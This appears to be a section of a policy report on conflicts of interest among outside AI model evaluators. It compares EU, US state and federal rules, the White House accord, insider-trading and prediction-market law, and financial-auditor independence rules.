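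The European Commission can also test a model itself or appoint experts to do it, with much stronger powers than any testers have negotiated for themselves. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets it demand source code, model weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the experts are testing. A month after the act took effect, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", which the Commission could already require in Europe.

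When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with an AI company, and any contracts the expert has had with the developer or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and stay independent throughout the appointment. The developer can object to an expert, with reasons, and the Commission can end an appointment if serious doubts arise.

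Other EU bodies are stricter. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, notes that the European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for a drug company in the past three years, and that the European Food Safety Authority asks about interests over the past five years. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wanted the Commission to add a declaration of interests and a 12-month ban on joining an AI developer afterwards. The final rules include the declaration but not the ban.

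Uuk also recognised that few people are qualified, and proposed letting experts come straight from an AI company until August 2028. That would bring in people who know the models well, but it would also allow the Friday-to-Monday move that Bak-Coleman criticises in AEF-1. A sensible compromise would be to admit such people but bar them from working on their former employer's models.

The rules could exclude some testers with their own businesses, because experts must be independent of companies that provide AI systems as well as those that build general-purpose models. The founder of a start-up that sells AI software for contract review would probably fail this test. Apollo Research might too, if its monitoring product counts as an AI system. The Commission has to weigh these ties rather than apply a fixed ban, so how strict the requirement is in practice will depend largely on its first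 appointments.

Experts who do qualify must keep what they learn secret, but the rules on their appointment do not expressly forbid them to use it. The same regulation is stricter with a developer's outside advisers, who may read confidential documents in the case file when the Commission accuses the developer of breaking the Act. They may use those documents only for the case and related proceedings, and they must tell the Commission if they take a job with that developer or one of its competitors within three years after the investigation. The Commission could fairly easily have put the same conditions on the experts who test the model.

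These rules apply only to experts the Commission appoints. The Commission will usually investigate models already on sale, so its experts should have less of a head start than testers invited by developers before release.

### State laws and federal bills

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models must publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require developers to use outside evaluators, and it does not define independence.

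SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A developer that called a tester independent while hiding a large consulting contract might break this rule. Nobody appears to have tested this in court, and only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. The act creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and so has experience with conflicts of interest.

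Congress has not passed a comparable law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would make developers submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 would not require evaluators to have a licence.

There is a reasonable case for not licensing evaluators, because a licence could shut out university groups and small nonprofits that cannot afford the paperwork. But without licences, the government has nothing to take away from an evaluator who hides a conflict of interest. Anthropic also has a stake in whether evaluators are licensed, since it would be one of the companies they evaluate. A public register would be a cheaper alternative. Anyone could work as an evaluator after declaring their interests, and the government could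 remove people who lied.

### The White House accord

The main federal policy is a voluntary accord that President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

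The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Oversight by competitors is itself a source of conflicts of interest, so it does not solve the problem of an evaluator with ties to a competitor.

OpenAI presents its embedded pilots as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise. The accord calls only for an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, so a consulting firm that reviewed documents for a week might satisfy it.

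The accord also does not define who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, because the accord does not set qualifications or say how to handle conflicts. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then issues a favourable report on them. The criticism is correct, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain business if accreditation became normal.

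In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

The White House published these deadlines on 3 December. If a company had opened a public call for evaluators the next day and left it open for 20 business days, as in the EU code's example, the call would have closed too late. A company that does not already have an evaluator will therefore probably hire one it knows.

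A separate federal framework covers the testing of advanced models before release. It is also voluntary, and the White House decided not to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports that only companies that may take part will know the details. If the framework contains rules on conflicts of interest, a tester's competitors cannot check whether the tester follows them.

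### Government testers

The strictest American rules apply to the government's own staff. The federal centre that tests AI models had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it. Developers often give the centre versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none.

Federal employees commit a crime if they take part in a matter that affects their financial interests, with some exceptions for small holdings. The ban also covers the interests of a spouse, a minor child or any organisation the employee is negotiating a job with. A federal tester in the same position as the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic would therefore have had to step aside or get a waiver, not just disclose the talks.

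Ethics rules also forbid federal employees to use non-public information for their own or anyone else's private gain. The ban covers products and bets as well as shares, so it is much broader than the rules for outside testers. But it does not protect the centre from political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

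### When is it illegal to trade on a test?

American insider-trading law grew out of a general ban on fraud in buying or selling securities, such as shares, bonds and options. The usual offender is a director or employee who trades their own company's shares. An outside tester has no obvious duty to the AI company's shareholders, so prosecutors would probably rely on the misappropriation theory, which the Supreme Court accepted in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997).

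James O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm whose client, Grand Metropolitan, was secretly planning to buy the food company Pillsbury. He bought Pillsbury shares and options, and made more than $4.3 million when the bid became public. He owed Pillsbury nothing, but he had deceived his firm and its client. The Court's reasoning has four steps:

1. The trader has information that is not public and that a reasonable investor would consider important.
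2. The trader owes a duty of trust or confidence to whoever supplied it.
3. The trader uses it to buy or sell securities without telling the supplier. This is deception, because the trader is pretending to be loyal.
4. The deception and the trade happen together, so the fraud is connected with a securities transaction.

A tester might find that an unreleased Google model is far better than its competitors and buy shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, a week before the launch. The first step is uncertain here, because Alphabet makes most of its money from advertising and one good test result may not matter much to investors. A discovery that would delay the launch by six months is more likely to matter to them.

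The second step depends on the contract. Under a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, an agreement to keep information confidential is enough to create the duty. But in 2009 a federal judge dismissed the SEC's case against the investor Mark Cuban, holding that the agreement must also include a promise not to use the information. An appeals court revived the case in 2010 without settling that question. A tester who signed a plain NDA might therefore be able to argue that they had no such duty, but would have very little basis for that argument if the contract also limited what the information could be used for, as OpenAI's does.

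If the tester then buys the shares without telling Google, the last two steps follow easily. The tester would also be at legal risk after tipping off a friend, whether for money or as a gift.

Insider trading law can also cover trades in companies other than the developer. O'Hagan's firm worked for Grand Metropolitan, but he traded in Pillsbury. A tester who learns that a new model can review 500-page contracts could break the law by betting against a listed legal software company, even if the developer itself is not listed. Prosecutors would still have to show that the information was important to the software company's investors.

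Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, while METR's staff were still working inside the company. Nothing public suggests that any of them traded, but the case shows how long the restriction on trading can last. The ban on fraud also covers private shares, so an evaluator who already owned some could not safely sell them after finding a serious flaw. An evaluator also could not safely buy shares in the offering based on a good result that investors had not seen.

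Publishing the report would normally end the problem by making its findings public. But Anthropic redacted much of METR's most informative evidence, so anyone who saw that evidence may still know something important that investors do not. They should probably avoid Anthropic's shares until the evidence is public or no longer matters.

Under the misappropriation theory, a tester who openly tells the developer about a planned trade has not deceived it, and so has not committed this kind of fraud. The Court accepted this result, though the trader could still be liable under state law. A developer can close this gap by forbidding testers to trade in its shares and those of its main competitors, suppliers and customers. EU law does not require deception, so anyone who trades on inside information they got through their work can be guilty.

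### Bets on prediction markets

A bet on a model's launch date is usually not a trade in securities, so the SEC's rules may not apply. In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates exchanges that offer such bets as derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else). Its anti-fraud rule closely follows the SEC's and also covers people who trade on information they have misused. A tester who signed an NDA and then bet on a regulated exchange could therefore be liable.

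Courts have disagreed about whether federal derivatives law or state gambling law governs some of these contracts, though most of the disputes concern sport. Commodity law has traditionally let businesses trade on their own private plans. For example, a grain company may sell futures because it knows its harvest will be large. By the same reasoning, an AI company might be allowed to bet on its own launch date, or to let a tester do so, although the people on the other side of the bet would lose just as much.

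Offshore markets are even harder to police, especially if they let people bet anonymously. Prosecutors might use the general wire fraud law instead. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a newspaper's confidential business information was its property, and upheld the conviction of a columnist who had used it in a trading scheme. A developer's confidential launch date could also count as property, but the developer would first have to notice that someone had bet on it.

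### What financial auditors may not do

Financial auditors have much more specific rules, many of which date from the collapse of Enron. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it, so Andersen risked losing more than the audit fee if it audited Enron strictly. Congress responded to the collapse with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002.

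The Act bans auditors of listed companies from selling those clients eight kinds of service, including bookkeeping, designing financial systems and acting as managers. It also lets regulators ban more. One reason for the bans is that auditors should not check their own work. Goodfire could break a similar rule, because it will help OpenAI debug its training runs and also publish findings about those runs.

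SEC rules bar an audit firm, the people working on the audit and their immediate families from owning any shares in the client. The rules also restrict the jobs and large shareholdings of close relatives, including parents and siblings, whom AEF-1's specific questions don't cover.

Under the cool-off rule, if someone who worked on a company's audit becomes its chief executive or takes a top finance job there within a year, the audit firm cannot audit the company for that period. Because the ban falls on the firm rather than the individual, the firm has a strong reason to watch its own staff. Most other jobs don't trigger the rule. An AI version would need a different list of posts, such as head of safety, since a developer's finance director has little influence over red teaming.

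| | Auditors of US listed companies | Experts the European Commission appoints | Evaluators under the White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them? | A committee of independent directors | The Commission | The developer |
| Can they sell the company other services? | Not those on the banned list | The Commission weighs recent contracts | No stated limit |
| Can they own its shares? | No | The Commission weighs shared ownership | No stated limit |
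| Can they take a job there afterwards? | Yes, but a top finance job can cost their firm the audit for a year | No stated limit | No stated limit |
| Can they use what they learn in their own product? | They must keep it confidential | They must keep it confidential, with no express limit on use | No stated limit |

The AI rules could include auditors' bans on owning shares in a client and on checking one's own work, almost unchanged. A complete ban on other services would be harder to adopt, because some AI evaluators depend on selling tools or advice. Even auditors may provide tax advice if the client's audit committee approves it first.

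### Do any of these rules protect a tester's rivals?

Hardly any laws or official rules address red teamers who use early access to AI models for their own research or business. The rules for auditors aim to prevent biased reports, and auditors seldom have research or products that would benefit from seeing a client's accounts early. Insider-trading law protects investors and the source of the information. It does not apply if a tester uses early access to write a paper or build a product without trading securities.

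Trade-secret law applies to some products that testers build. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an AI company can sue a tester who uses its secrets in breach of a duty to limit their use. The Act generally does not cover skill, so a tester can still use what they have learned about prompting from months of practice. Only the owner of the secret can sue under the Act, so a rival who lost customers to the tester's product has no claim. Competition law is unlikely to help the rival either, because American companies can generally choose whom they deal with.

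The two closest precedents are the ethics rules for federal employees and the EU's limits on advisers who read a case file. Both restrict the use of information as well as its disclosure. A sentence or two could adapt either one to cover outside testers, but a tester's rival would still depend on an official to notice the misuse and act on it.
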